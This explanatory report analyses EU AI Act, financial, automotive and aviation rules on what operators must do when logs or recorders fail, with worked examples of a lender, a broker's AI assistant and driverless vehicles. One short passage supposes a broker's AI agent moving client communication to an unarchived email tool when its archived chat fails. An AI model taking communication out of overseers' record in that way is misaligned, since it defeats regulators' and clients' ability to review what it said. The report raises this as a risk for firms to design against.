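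The answer changes if people rely on the log to keep the system safe. One of AESIA's examples is a system that gives insulin to diabetic patients. Its log holds each dose, the patient's glucose levels before and after, and alerts about patterns such as too many doses in a short time. If the alerts depend on the log, losing the log removes a safeguard against an overdose, and the deployer would then have good reason to consider that the system presents a risk. Stopping the system could also hurt the patient, but Article 26 has no exception for systems that are dangerous to switch off, so a hospital would need another way to give insulin before it could safely comply.

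A provider can also create a duty to halt by writing one into the instructions for use, which Article 26 requires deployers to take appropriate measures to follow. If a vendor's instructions forbid scoring applicants while logging is down, a lender that continues is likely to breach Article 26 even if no applicant is harmed. Article 13 of the original Act already requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, so the instructions are a natural place to cover logging failures too.

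Regulated financial firms count as having met the monitoring obligation in Article 26 if they comply with the governance rules in financial services law. This exemption refers only to monitoring, so their duties to suspend use and report serious incidents probably still apply.

### Is a logging gap a reportable serious incident?

A logging gap alone is probably not a serious incident. The original Act defines one as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

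- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Missing records are not on the list. A provider could also argue that a failed log store is not a malfunction of the AI system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on AI logging, notes that the logging components and storage are not necessarily part of the AI system.

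The word "indirectly" makes this less certain. Suppose the lender's model begins rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin, and an alarm that reads the log would have caught this on the first day. If the log is down for two weeks, the discrimination continues throughout, caused by the faulty model but prolonged by the logging failure.

A gap in the logs can also lead to a breach later. When a deployer uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the lender has lost the record and cannot reproduce the score, it may be unable to give one. That failure could plausibly count as breaching an obligation that protects fundamental rights, though this is open to argument.

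Deployers who identify a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident once it has established that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and some other cases. Missing logs make it harder to establish whether the system was the cause, so a provider that waits for proof could miss the deadline.

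Under the Digital Omnibus, some providers report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, instead of a national authority. The agent platform could be one of them if it builds its own general-purpose model and a customer uses its agents for a high-risk purpose such as screening job applicants.

### Fines

Providers that breach Articles 12, 19 or 20, and deployers that breach Article 26, face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized enterprises and, since the Digital Omnibus, to somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps. A company with a turnover of €100 million would therefore face a maximum fine of €3 million if it qualified as a small mid-cap and €15 million if it did not.

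These are maximums, and member states may also use warnings and other non-monetary measures. When authorities set a fine, they consider how long the breach lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional or negligent, and whether the operator reported it. A ten-minute outage that staff noticed and repaired should therefore lead to a much lighter penalty than one that went unnoticed for weeks.

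Hiding a gap can be a separate offence. Anyone who gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, with the same rule about which figure applies. A provider that hands over a log with a week missing and does not mention the gap could face this fine even if no one was to blame for the logging failure.

The AI Office can also order the companies it supervises to retain data, and can impose daily penalties on those that ignore its decisions. It has five years to act, counted from the infringement or, if the infringement is continuing, from the day it ends. Companies must keep logs for at least six months, so one that deletes them as soon as it is allowed to may have no evidence left to defend itself with.

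### What the draft standards leave to the provider

Technical standards could settle what the Act leaves open. If the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, systems that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. For logging, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out the technical side, and CEN's European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects that work to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this division of labour as deliberate.

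Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 is yet available as a finished European standard. In June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, now lists ISO/IEC 24970 with a 2026 number but still lists its European version as a final draft. The planned European publication dates are 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for ISO/IEC 24970. If the committees meet these dates, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to apply the standards before the duties start.

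The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires the technical documentation to specify, as applicable, the handling of logging failures, such as how the AI system reacts when log memory overflows. The provider must also explain and justify limits on memory, storage and processing power. A separate clause covers monitoring the logging component itself for anomalies.

The documentation rule does not prescribe how a provider must react to a logging failure. A provider could write that the model continues for ten hours on a local spool and then refuses new applications, or that it continues indefinitely and overwrites the oldest records. Both describe how the provider handles the failure. The Common Criteria also allow a choice of responses when audit storage is full, but only from a short list of actions.

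According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German technology association, the ISO/IEC draft also requires logs to capture how a system handles errors, including retries, fallbacks, notices to users and recovery steps. Logs needed for legal purposes must have persistent storage and secure backups. If a provider treats a logging failure as such an error, the log should later show when recording stopped and what the system did in the meantime. The system would have to store those details elsewhere until logging resumed.

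CEN's draft comes closer to a test of whether a gap in the logs matters. For Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to use a system's automatic logs to reconstruct a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning. The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A few missing seconds would rarely prevent this, but a missing month could. The draft therefore gives some support to the strict reading too, although it describes logging as a designed capability.

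The provider decides how much traceability a system needs based on the hazards it creates. One factor in CEN's draft is whether the harm would be irreversible. If so, the provider must keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its source, which may take longer than six months. A family that loses a house because a model wrongly refused a mortgage might not learn the reason for years. A gap in the log is more harmful for a system like that, because people may still need the missing records long afterwards.

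CEN also defines an "event" to include an expected change that does not happen. If the lender's service is expected to write 1,000 records an hour and writes none, that absence could be an event worth logging. But the provider still chooses which events to log, how long a gap to tolerate and whether to stop the service.

### How the rules apply to the lender

The lender's model is high-risk because it assesses individuals' creditworthiness. Annex III exempts systems that detect financial fraud and does not cover models that score only companies. If the lender puts its own model into service before 2 December 2027 and makes no significant design changes afterwards, Articles 12, 19, 20 and 26 will not apply to it. Suppose instead that the lender builds a new model and launches it in January 2028. The lender is then both provider and deployer.

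If the lender has a spool, a ten-minute outage leaves no gap in the logs and nothing to correct. Without one, the lender could lose about 83 records. The model would probably still conform to Article 12, but the lender would have failed to keep logs that its system generated. It would have little reason to suspend the model, but good reason to identify the affected applicants and preserve their application data so that it can reproduce their scores if anyone asks.

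A long silent failure is much harder to defend. Microsoft's log uploads were interrupted for 17 days in September 2024. In a failure of that length, the lender would make 408,000 credit decisions without records. It could hardly argue that this was a passing fault in a sound design, because a sound design would have raised an alarm. As provider, the lender would have to correct the system at once, and disabling it would be appropriate if the repair took long. As deployer, it would have to suspend the model if the log was its only means of checking for discrimination.

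The lender also could not defend itself just by showing that nobody knew about the failure. Article 20 applies as soon as a provider has "reason to consider" that a system does not conform. An empty log from a model deciding 1,000 applications an hour probably gives the provider that reason, even if nobody has checked the log.

The lender could keep lending while the model was suspended, since staff could assess applications by hand. But at ten minutes per application, it would need about 167 people working at once to keep up. In practice most applicants would have to wait, so the lender has a strong incentive to repair the log before the Act obliges it to switch the model off.

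## What financial record-keeping rules require when recording fails

Regulated firms keep their AI logs under financial services law, which exists partly so that a regulator can reconstruct a trade years later. It applies whether a person or an AI system did the work. None of the main US or EU rules requires a firm to close when it cannot record. The US rules require complete and reliable records but let the firm decide how to keep them. The EU's rules for investment firms go further and come close to forbidding certain business on any phone line or chat channel that the firm is not recording.

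### US rules leave the means to the firm

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4 governs how stockbrokers preserve records. Before 2022, brokers had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). According to the SEC's guide to its amendments, brokers can now use an audit trail instead, which must let them recreate the original of any changed or deleted record.

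Both options protect records that have already reached storage. Two other parts of the SEC's final rule (Federal Register, 2022) matter more during an outage. The system must automatically verify that it is storing records completely and accurately, and the broker must have a backup system or other redundancy. A broker whose archive silently dropped messages for a week would struggle to show that its automatic checks worked. But a check inside the archive cannot detect conversations that never arrived, so the broker also needs a count of conversations from the system where they took place.

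Rule 17a-4 does not require a broker to stop trading while its archive is down, but it does not excuse missing records either. A broker that keeps trading without a spool to hold its records risks losing more of them the longer the outage lasts. Ordinary software can overwrite a spool, so records held there probably meet neither the WORM standard nor the audit-trail standard until they reach the archive.

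The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps, is less specific still. Its Rule 1.31 governs the form of records and how firms produce them for the regulator, while other CFTC rules list the records firms must keep. In the Federal Register (2017), the CFTC described its rewrite of the rule as a "less-prescriptive, principles-based approach". Firms must keep records in a way that ensures their authenticity and reliability, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), and must keep electronic records readily accessible for the whole retention period. A firm whose archive is unsearchable for an afternoon therefore may not meet Rule 1.31, even if every new record is safe in a spool.

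### EU rules can close a single channel

The EU's main law on investment services is the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, MiFID II. It has separate rules for the details of an order and for the conversation that led to it.

The rule on orders is stricter. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), which fills in the directive's details, an investment firm must "immediately record" every initial client order and every initial decision to deal. The articles on order records make no exception for broken equipment. The firm may write the record just after the order arrives, so the rule isn't record-before-act. The firm can also choose its technology, so if its order database failed, a clerk could probably write down one order a minute by hand. No clerk could keep up with a trading agent that made 100 decisions a second, so that agent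 would have to stop or break the rule.

The rule on conversations is less strict. Article 16 of the directive, which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reproduces in *Article 16 Organisational requirements*, requires firms to take "all reasonable steps" to record phone calls and electronic messages about client orders. This includes conversations that were meant to lead to a trade but did not. Firms must also take all reasonable steps to keep staff from holding such conversations on private devices that the firm cannot record.

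ESMA's guidance comes close to requiring a halt. *Recording of telephone conversations and electronic communications* (2016), one of a series of answers ESMA published to questions about MiFID II, tells firms to ensure that no relevant conversation runs through a system "not recorded". Read literally, that covers a phone line whose recorder has just broken, so staff would have to stop discussing orders on that line, though the rest of the firm could carry on.

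The literal reading may be wrong. ESMA was explaining which conversations firms must record, not what to do when recording fails, and its answers cannot override the directive's "reasonable steps" standard. The delegated regulation also provides for exceptional circumstances in which a firm cannot record. The firm's written policy must say what staff do in those circumstances, and the firm must keep evidence of them for the regulator.

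Article 16 also requires firms to take reasonable steps to keep investment services continuous and regular. Under the European Commission's delegated regulation, a firm's continuity policy should aim to maintain services during an interruption or, where that is not possible, to resume them in good time. A broker that closed every desk because one recorder had failed would have difficulty reconciling that decision with the policy.

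### What regulators told firms whose recorders did not work

The clearest guidance dates from March 2020, when the pandemic sent traders home to phones that their employers could not record. ESMA's *COVID-19* (2020) sets out what firms should do, roughly in this order:

1. Move the conversation to a channel the firm can record, such as electronic messages.
2. If that is not practicable, consider alternatives such as written notes, after telling the client that the firm cannot record the call and will take notes instead.
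3. Monitor the affected orders and transactions more closely and review them afterwards.
4. Restore recording as soon as possible.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority also expected firms to keep recording. Firms that could not were to notify the regulator, according to the National Law Review's *ESMA Publishes Statement on MiFID II Telephone Conversation Requirements*.

ESMA let firms continue without recordings only in exceptional circumstances and after they had tried the alternatives. A national lockdown qualifies as exceptional, but a full disk probably does not, because the firm could have foreseen it.

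*Recording telephone conversations and electronic communications under COBS 11.8* (2008), guidelines from four trade associations (APCIMS, FOA, ISDA and LIBA) on the UK rules of the time, is more lenient. The associations thought that if a firm had taken reasonable steps to install and maintain a reasonably reliable recorder, a technical hitch would not by itself breach the rules, although frequent hitches might. They also thought that a firm with good reason to trust its recorder needed no duplicate, and that cost could justify having no recorder at an emergency site. The regulator never formally confirmed the guidelines, and the cost argument is now weak for text, because a second copy of a day's chats costs almost nothing.

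Written notes are also weak evidence. German banks had to keep written minutes of investment advice from 2010, but legislators replaced them with recordings in 2018 because the minutes had proved inadequate. When BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, asked banks for samples early that year, nearly one in five recordings was incomplete, according to BaFin's *Taping* (2018). Often an adviser had recorded only a summary "for the supervisory authority" after the consultation, which BaFin said was not allowed. BaFin still judged the banks' start positive overall and said they were gradually solving the problems.

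BaFin was stricter about clients who refuse to be recorded. The bank may not provide them with investment services by phone, because otherwise some clients would have better protection than others. The same reasoning applies to clients who call while the recorder is broken, and those clients did not choose to go without the protection.

### The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires firms to detect failed logging

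A firm can move clients to another channel only if it knows that recording has stopped. MiFID II relies partly on periodic checks. ESMA's *Suitability and appropriateness* (2016) describes monitoring the recordings as necessary to ensure that a firm meets its recording duties. But a firm that samples its recordings once a month could miss a failure for weeks.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets information technology rules for banks, investment firms and other financial companies, addresses the problem more directly. Article 12 of its technical standard on risk management, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), requires firms to have "measures to detect a failure of logging systems". Firms must also protect logs from tampering, deletion and unauthorised access, and synchronise their clocks so that records from different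 machines can form one sequence.

Article 12 does not prescribe an alarm, set a maximum delay or require anything to stop. NIST's control AU-5 is similar, though it does make the organisation choose how quickly to alert someone. Still, a logging failure that went unnoticed for weeks would be strong evidence that a firm's detection measures were inadequate. The AI Act's articles on logging do not require firms to detect such failures, so if the lender is a bank, its clearest duty to do so comes from DORA.

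Unlike MiFID II's recordings of client conversations, DORA's logs cover access to systems, changes to software, capacity, computer operations and network traffic, in enough detail to detect unusual activity. They would show that somebody changed a trading assistant's settings at 09:55, but not necessarily what the assistant told a client at 10:05. A firm could have perfect DORA logs and no record of its clients' conversations, or the reverse.

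### Penalties for broken recorders and for unapproved messaging

In early 2025, BaFin fined Deutsche Bank €23.05 million for several organisational breaches, including failures to record phone calls, according to *BaFin Record Keeping Requirements*, a page by the compliance software vendor SteelEye. The total does not show how large the fine would have been for the missing recordings alone.

The largest record-keeping penalties in the United States came from the SEC's "off-channel" cases against firms whose staff discussed business through messaging channels that the firms had not approved and did not archive. The penalties came to more than $2.2 billion, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*. The archives in such cases can be working perfectly, because the missing messages never passed through them. The total is therefore a poor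 guide to what a firm would pay for a crashed server.

The two problems may still look alike to a regulator, who finds a missing message either way. SIFMA, the main US securities trade association, complains that the SEC applies its rules as strict liability, so a firm is liable for a missing record however hard it tried to comply. If SIFMA is right, a US broker has less protection after an innocent outage than a European one, which can point to the reasonable steps it took. SIFMA has an obvious interest in milder rules, but its request in SIFMA (2025) for "safe harbors", conditions under which a firm would count as compliant, suggests that its members do not feel safe relying on good faith.

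AI agents could blur the distinction. Suppose a broker's agent can reach clients through an archived chat and an unarchived email tool. If the chat fails and the agent switches to email, it has gone off-channel without anyone deciding to evade the rules. The broker can prevent this by giving the agent only tools connected to the archive, much as MiFID II requires firms to prevent staff from using devices the firm cannot record.

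### How the rules reach AI assistants and agents

US regulators have not written separate retention rules for AI. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that a July 2026 panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers said existing duties generally apply whether a human or an AI system did the work. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers under the SEC, takes the same position. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes FINRA's rules as technologically neutral and lists record-keeping among the duties that generative AI can affect.

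The report also lists monitoring among the practices that firms "may want to consider". Monitoring "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting", as well as tracking which model version the firm used and when. The law firm Debevoise's analysis, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), finds this much more specific than the previous year's report. Archive Intel, a vendor, argues on its blog that the sentence about logs is a suggestion for governing AI systems and does not extend the retention rules to every prompt. The report's use of "may" in both phrases supports that view.

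Archive Intel also notes that FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a human or an AI system generated them. The messages between a customer and a broker's AI assistant are therefore probably business communications, which the broker has to keep. The broker may not have to keep the hidden instructions, retrieved documents and intermediate steps behind each reply, but without them it may be unable to explain why the assistant recommended a particular fund.

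FINRA warns that when AI agents act on their own, complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, where a human should review them, and how to restrict what the agent can do. It gives no advice on what to do with an agent when tracking fails. A firm that follows all three suggestions would still have the means to respond, because the controls that restrict an agent in normal use can also put it into degraded mode.

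The US rules may change. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC's agenda for October listed two record-keeping proposals. One would clarify or remove the test of whether a message relates to a broker's "business as such", which helps determine whether the broker must keep it. The law firm Gibson Dunn describes a proposal that would exclude inputs to and outputs from AI tools from the communications that firms must retain. This exclusion makes sense for an employee's request to tidy up a paragraph, but read broadly, it could also cover every reply from a customer-facing assistant.

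MiFID II's general wording covers AI assistants. The delegated regulation requires recording arrangements to be technology-neutral, and BaFin's account of the rules includes online chats. The duty to take all reasonable steps is harder to apply, because it covers equipment that a firm provides to "an employee or contractor" or allows them to use, and a chatbot on the firm's server is neither an employee nor a contractor. But the directive separately requires the firm's records to include electronic communications about client orders, and ESMA's answers cover communications with a client in general, so a broker that relied on this gap would probably lose.

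### A broker's assistant loses its archive

Consider a European broker whose AI assistant discusses investments with clients and passes their orders to a separate order system. The assistant handles 600 conversations an hour, and 60 of them end in an order. At 10:00, during trading hours, the archive stops accepting transcripts, and engineers repair it at 12:30. If the assistant keeps running throughout and nothing else saves the transcripts, the broker loses the transcripts of 1,500 conversations, 150 of which led to orders.

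The order system still works, so the broker can show what each client bought or sold and when, but not what the assistant said beforehand. If a client later complains that the assistant called a risky bond safe, it is the client's word against the broker's. Disputes of this kind led German legislators to require documentation.

A spool would have avoided the problem. At 20 KB per conversation, storing every conversation from the outage would take only 30 MB. Because this is so little, a regulator would probably count a spool among the reasonable steps, and the broker would struggle to argue that not having one was an exceptional circumstance.

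Without a spool, the broker should follow ESMA's first step and move clients to a channel it can record, such as a recorded phone line or an order form that writes directly to the order system. If each call takes five minutes, five staff could handle the 60 orders an hour. Answering all 600 conversations would take 50 people, so most clients with general questions would have to wait.

The broker could not keep the assistant running for those questions just by switching off its ability to take orders. ESMA expects firms to record relevant conversations from start to end, because nobody can know at the outset whether one will lead to a trade. Its guidance also covers discussions of prices and solicitations that do not lead to a trade. In a 2017 answer, ESMA rejected the idea that the duty applies only to channels through which a firm can also execute orders. In degraded mode, the assistant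 could still reset a password or give the opening hours, but the software around it would have to block any discussion of particular investments.

ESMA's second step, taking written notes, makes little sense for a chatbot because a chat, unlike a phone call, is already text. If the assistant can save a summary somewhere, it can save the transcript there too. A summary written by the assistant would also leave the broker relying on the system whose conduct is in dispute.

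Closing the assistant can also hurt clients. Suppose a client wants to sell 1,000 shares at €50 but cannot reach the broker until 12:30, when the price has fallen 4%. The client has lost €2,000 because of a fault in a transcript archive. The broker's duty of continuity therefore matters most for clients who want to sell or to cancel an order, and the broker should give them priority on the phone line.

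Much depends on how soon the broker notices the failure and acts. If an alarm sounds at 10:05 and staff close the assistant at once, about 50 conversations and five orders are missing from the records. The broker can review the five orders, contact the clients and keep evidence of the fault for the regulator. It would then have a good argument that it took reasonable steps. If staff see the alarm but leave the assistant running until 12:30, they knowingly let another 1,450 conversations go unrecorded. A regulator might then treat the case more like a trader knowingly using an unrecorded phone than like a broken recorder.

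A US broker in the same position would face no instruction like ESMA's to keep clients off unrecorded systems, so it could leave the assistant open without breaking a rule that requires a halt. But it would still have to keep records of its business communications with customers under SEC rules, and if liability is strict, it could be liable even for the 50 conversations lost before the alarm.

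## Automated cars and aircraft with a failed recorder

When a broker's archive fails, EU financial rules push the broker towards another channel. UN rules for some automated cars directly prohibit a car from driving itself unless its recorder works. Aircraft may take off with a broken recorder, but only for a limited time.

### The recorder condition in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets the requirements for approving automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. They work only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must stay belted in the seat and be able to take over.

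*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires every vehicle with this system to carry a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). A DSSAD holds far less than an AI agent's audit log. It stores a short entry when, for example, the driver switches the system on or overrides it by steering, an emergency manoeuvre starts, or the car detects a collision. Each entry gives the type of event, the reason where relevant, the date, and the time to within a second. Investigators must also be able to tell which software version was running.

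These entries help show whether the system or the driver was in control. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary from the British transport research organisation TRL, explains that this helps determine who was responsible at the time of an incident.

Paragraph 6.2.3 lists seven conditions for activating the system, one of which is that the "DSSAD is operational". If any of them stops being met during a journey, the system must immediately issue a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, unless the Regulation specifies otherwise. When the driver seems unavailable, for instance, the system may first give a warning for up to 15 seconds. The section on the DSSAD contains no such grace period.

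A separate condition covers failures that affect the system's safe operation or functionality, and a car with a failed recorder can steer and brake as well as before. The recorder condition therefore makes the automated function unavailable mainly because evidence would be missing. The US military's 2015 rule for Windows servers had a similar aim, but administrators could claim an exception if availability mattered more.

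*UN Regulation No 157* (2021) already contained the recorder condition, and it limited the system to passenger cars and 60 km/h. Two amendments left the condition unchanged. The first extended the rules to buses and lorries in 2022, and the other, in force since January 2023, raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

Paragraph 8.6.1 requires the DSSAD to be able to signal to the driving system that it is operational. If the driving system treats a missing signal as a failure, it will detect when the recorder loses power. The signal is less useful if the recorder reports that it is working while storing unreadable entries. Approval authorities therefore must state whether they have verified the manufacturer's documentation of a "data integrity self-check".

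A full recorder does not count as a failed one. Under paragraph 8.4.2, new entries replace the oldest when storage is full, subject to the applicable rules on data availability. The paragraph also requires the manufacturer to document the storage capacity. Windows, by contrast, can halt when its audit log is full if CrashOnAuditFail is switched on.

Overwriting old entries is easier to accept in a car because new ones accumulate slowly and investigators mostly need the latest. A note in the Regulation mentions a capacity of 2,500 timestamps for six months of use, or about 14 a day. The lender's credit decisions would fill that capacity in two and a half hours, and the agent platform's events would fill it in 1.25 seconds.

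Overwriting can still destroy the evidence investigators want most. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder stored only the latest two hours of sound, and it kept running after the landing until it recorded over the accident.

### How the car hands over control

Suppose the DSSAD fails while the car is driving itself on a motorway. The handover then runs as follows:

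1. The system issues the transition demand with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It also suspends anything unrelated to driving on the car's built-in screens.
2. The car keeps driving itself. It may slow down, but it normally may not stop unless traffic or an obstacle requires it.
3. Within four seconds, the warning becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.
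4. If the driver takes hold of the steering wheel and the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking their gaze, the system switches off.
5. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Some cars can change lanes to reach a hard shoulder, while others stop in their own lane.
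6. The system switches off once the car has stopped, and the car does not move again without manual input. The driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine, and only if the DSSAD is working again.

At 130 km/h, a car that held its speed for the first ten seconds would travel about 361 metres. Braking to a stop at the normal limit would take another nine seconds and 163 metres. If the driver did not respond, the car would therefore drive itself for at least 19 seconds and more than 500 metres after the recorder failed.

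This is a controlled stop, in which the system does not start a new automated journey without a recorder but allows time for a journey already under way to end safely. The car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure only if the failure affects safe operation or the ability to drive. A failed recorder alone would not normally qualify, so the driver gets the full ten seconds. The Windows halt gives users no comparable chance to finish their work.

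The drawback is a short gap in the evidence during the handover. The failed DSSAD would normally store the transition demand, the reason for it and the start of the manoeuvre. If the car crashed then, investigators might be unable to tell from the DSSAD whether the driver had taken over. Many cars also have an event data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and braking around a crash. These could help investigators reconstruct the crash, but they might not show who was driving.

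Obeying the rule also causes little disruption because the car enters a degraded mode rather than shutting down completely. The driver loses the automated function but can still drive home by hand.

### Vehicles with no driver to take over

A driverless taxi cannot hand over control to its passengers. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted a general regulation on automated driving systems, draft Regulation 185, for cars, buses, lorries and some smaller vehicles. According to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, manufacturers must have a safety management system that covers the automated system's whole life cycle.

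The draft is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the underlying treaty on 30 July 2026. The draft counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months (by the end of January 2027). If adopted, it enters into force the same day, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not yet apply it.

It is unclear whether the draft keeps Regulation 157's condition that a vehicle may drive itself only while its recorder works. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises working papers that put general DSSAD requirements in the main text and detailed ones in an annex. The recorder has to store more than under Regulation 157, including images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after an event such as a collision. The summaries do not mention the condition or rule it out.

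The draft generally leaves more to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, Japan's representative told the forum that the draft relies more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. So even without a fixed recorder condition, an approval authority could ask a manufacturer to justify what its vehicle does when the recorder fails.

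The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Under the original text on EUR-Lex, the automated driving system (ADS) must record listed events "whenever the ADS is activated". The rules also require a minimal risk manoeuvre if a failure prevents the system from driving, and a safe response to lesser faults. They do not expressly make driving conditional on a working recorder. A vehicle with a failed recorder could therefore breach the duty to record without having a clear duty to stop, much like a high-risk AI system under the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, so the current wording may differ.

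A strict recorder condition would be more disruptive in a driverless vehicle. Under the 2022 text, a vehicle that has made a minimal risk manoeuvre may move off only once its self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre has gone. If the cause were a failed recorder, the passengers would be stranded until someone repaired the recorder or fetched them. Some vehicles allow manual driving for maintenance or after such a stop, but the limit is 6 km/h, so reaching a depot 12 km away would take at least two hours.

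A milder rule would let the taxi finish its current trip but not start another. A 20-minute trip would leave a much longer gap in the record than the 19 seconds in the motorway example, but nobody would have to get out beside a busy road. Stopping early is easier to defend if the taxi is near a safe place to stop and its remote operator can quickly send another.

### Aircraft may fly with a failed recorder for a few days

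Airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the position of the controls, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores the crew's conversation and other sounds. Pilots can fly without either one. Airlines follow a minimum equipment list, which states what may be broken when an aircraft departs, under what conditions and for how long.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules. In 1990 and 1996, the NTSB pressed for shorter limits on how long aircraft could fly with a failed recorder. The FAA responded with a three-day repair interval.

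The two agencies have different responsibilities. Without the recording, investigators may never find the cause of a crash, and the same fault could bring down another aircraft. The FAA also has to consider what happens when a recorder fails at an airport with no spare. A ban on departure would ground the aircraft there, whereas short-term permission to fly lets the airline take it somewhere engineers can repair it.

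The limits depend on who operates the aircraft:

| Operator | Longest time with a failed recorder | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| US airlines | Three days | The other recorder must work |
| US private operators | 15 days, plus another 15 if a qualified person certifies that the repair needs more time | A dated entry in the maintenance records and a notice in the pilot's view |
| European airlines | Eight further flights or 72 hours, whichever comes first | The other recorder must work |

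The limit on the number of flights matters most for short routes. An aircraft that makes six flights a day would reach the European limit on the second day, but could make 18 flights in three days under the US limit. A long-haul aircraft that makes two flights a day would reach the 72-hour limit first, after only six flights.

These limits apply to departures. If a recorder fails in the air, the crew does not have to land, and the US rule for private operators expressly lets them continue the flight as planned. Regulation 157 would make an automated car hand over control in seconds. The difference is easier to understand given that a driver can take the wheel almost immediately, while an unplanned landing disrupts everyone on board and adds risks of its own. Human pilots also remain responsible for the flight, so a missing recording raises less doubt about who was in charge.

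### What carries over to AI services

The controlled stop also works well for AI services if the operator has worked out what a safe standstill is for each kind of task. The lender can finish the application in progress and send new ones to staff, who would soon fall behind. On the agent platform, an agent that has booked a flight but not the matching hotel may need to book the hotel or cancel the flight before it stops. If the platform took 19 seconds to stop and kept working at its normal rate, it would generate 38,000 events, while the lender would make about five decisions in the same time. The platform therefore needs somewhere to store records while it stops.

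AI services can also use a second recorder, and it is cheaper for them than for aircraft. An aircraft's recorders have to survive a crash, and each stores different data, so if one fails, the other replaces only part of what was lost. An AI operator can write the same record to two places, but this helps only if the two copies do not fail together. If both pass through the same collector, a bad setting like the one that caused Cloudflare to lose customers' logs could destroy both.

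Aviation's three days would be far too long for most AI services. In 72 hours, the lender would make 72,000 decisions without a record and the platform would generate about 518 million events. Europe's limit on the number of flights is a better model than its limit on hours because it caps the amount of unrecorded activity, though the right number for an AI service depends on the harm its actions can do. Most AI services are also easier to repair. Engineers can often fix a log collector remotely, so the operator has less need for a permission designed to let an aircraft reach a spare part.

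A more important difference is when people need the missing record. Fatal airline accidents happen less than once in a million flights, and a crash is obvious. Once an aircraft has landed safely after eight unrecorded flights, investigators will probably never need those recordings. But an applicant whom the lender wrongly rejects may not discover the error for years, so an outage that ends without complaints could still have hidden serious harm. A time-limited permission is therefore riskier for decisions about people than for flights. It is easier to justify for an agent whose failures show up quickly, such as one that resizes images.

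The aviation paperwork is worth copying despite these differences. A private US operator who flies with a failed recorder must note the date of the failure and put a notice where the pilot can see it. An AI operator could likewise note when logging failed and who allowed the service to continue, and tell customers that the logs are incomplete.

The European 72-hour allowance starts when someone finds the fault. If an AI service lost records unnoticed for 17 days, as Microsoft lost some of its logs in 2024, a three-day allowance starting on discovery would extend the gap to 20 days. If the three days instead ran from the last record known to be safe, they would expire before anyone noticed the fault, and the service would have to stop as soon as someone did.

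## Deciding which AI actions may continue without a record

An AI service can switch off some functions and keep others, unlike an aircraft with a failed recorder, which either departs or stays on the ground. On the agent platform, one agent might look up an invoice, correct the supplier's address and pay the bill within a minute. A missing record of the lookup will rarely matter, but a missing record of the payment might matter a great deal. The operator can therefore decide separately whether each type of action may continue. The general arguments for halting and for continuing apply much better to some types than to others.

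### The case for halting

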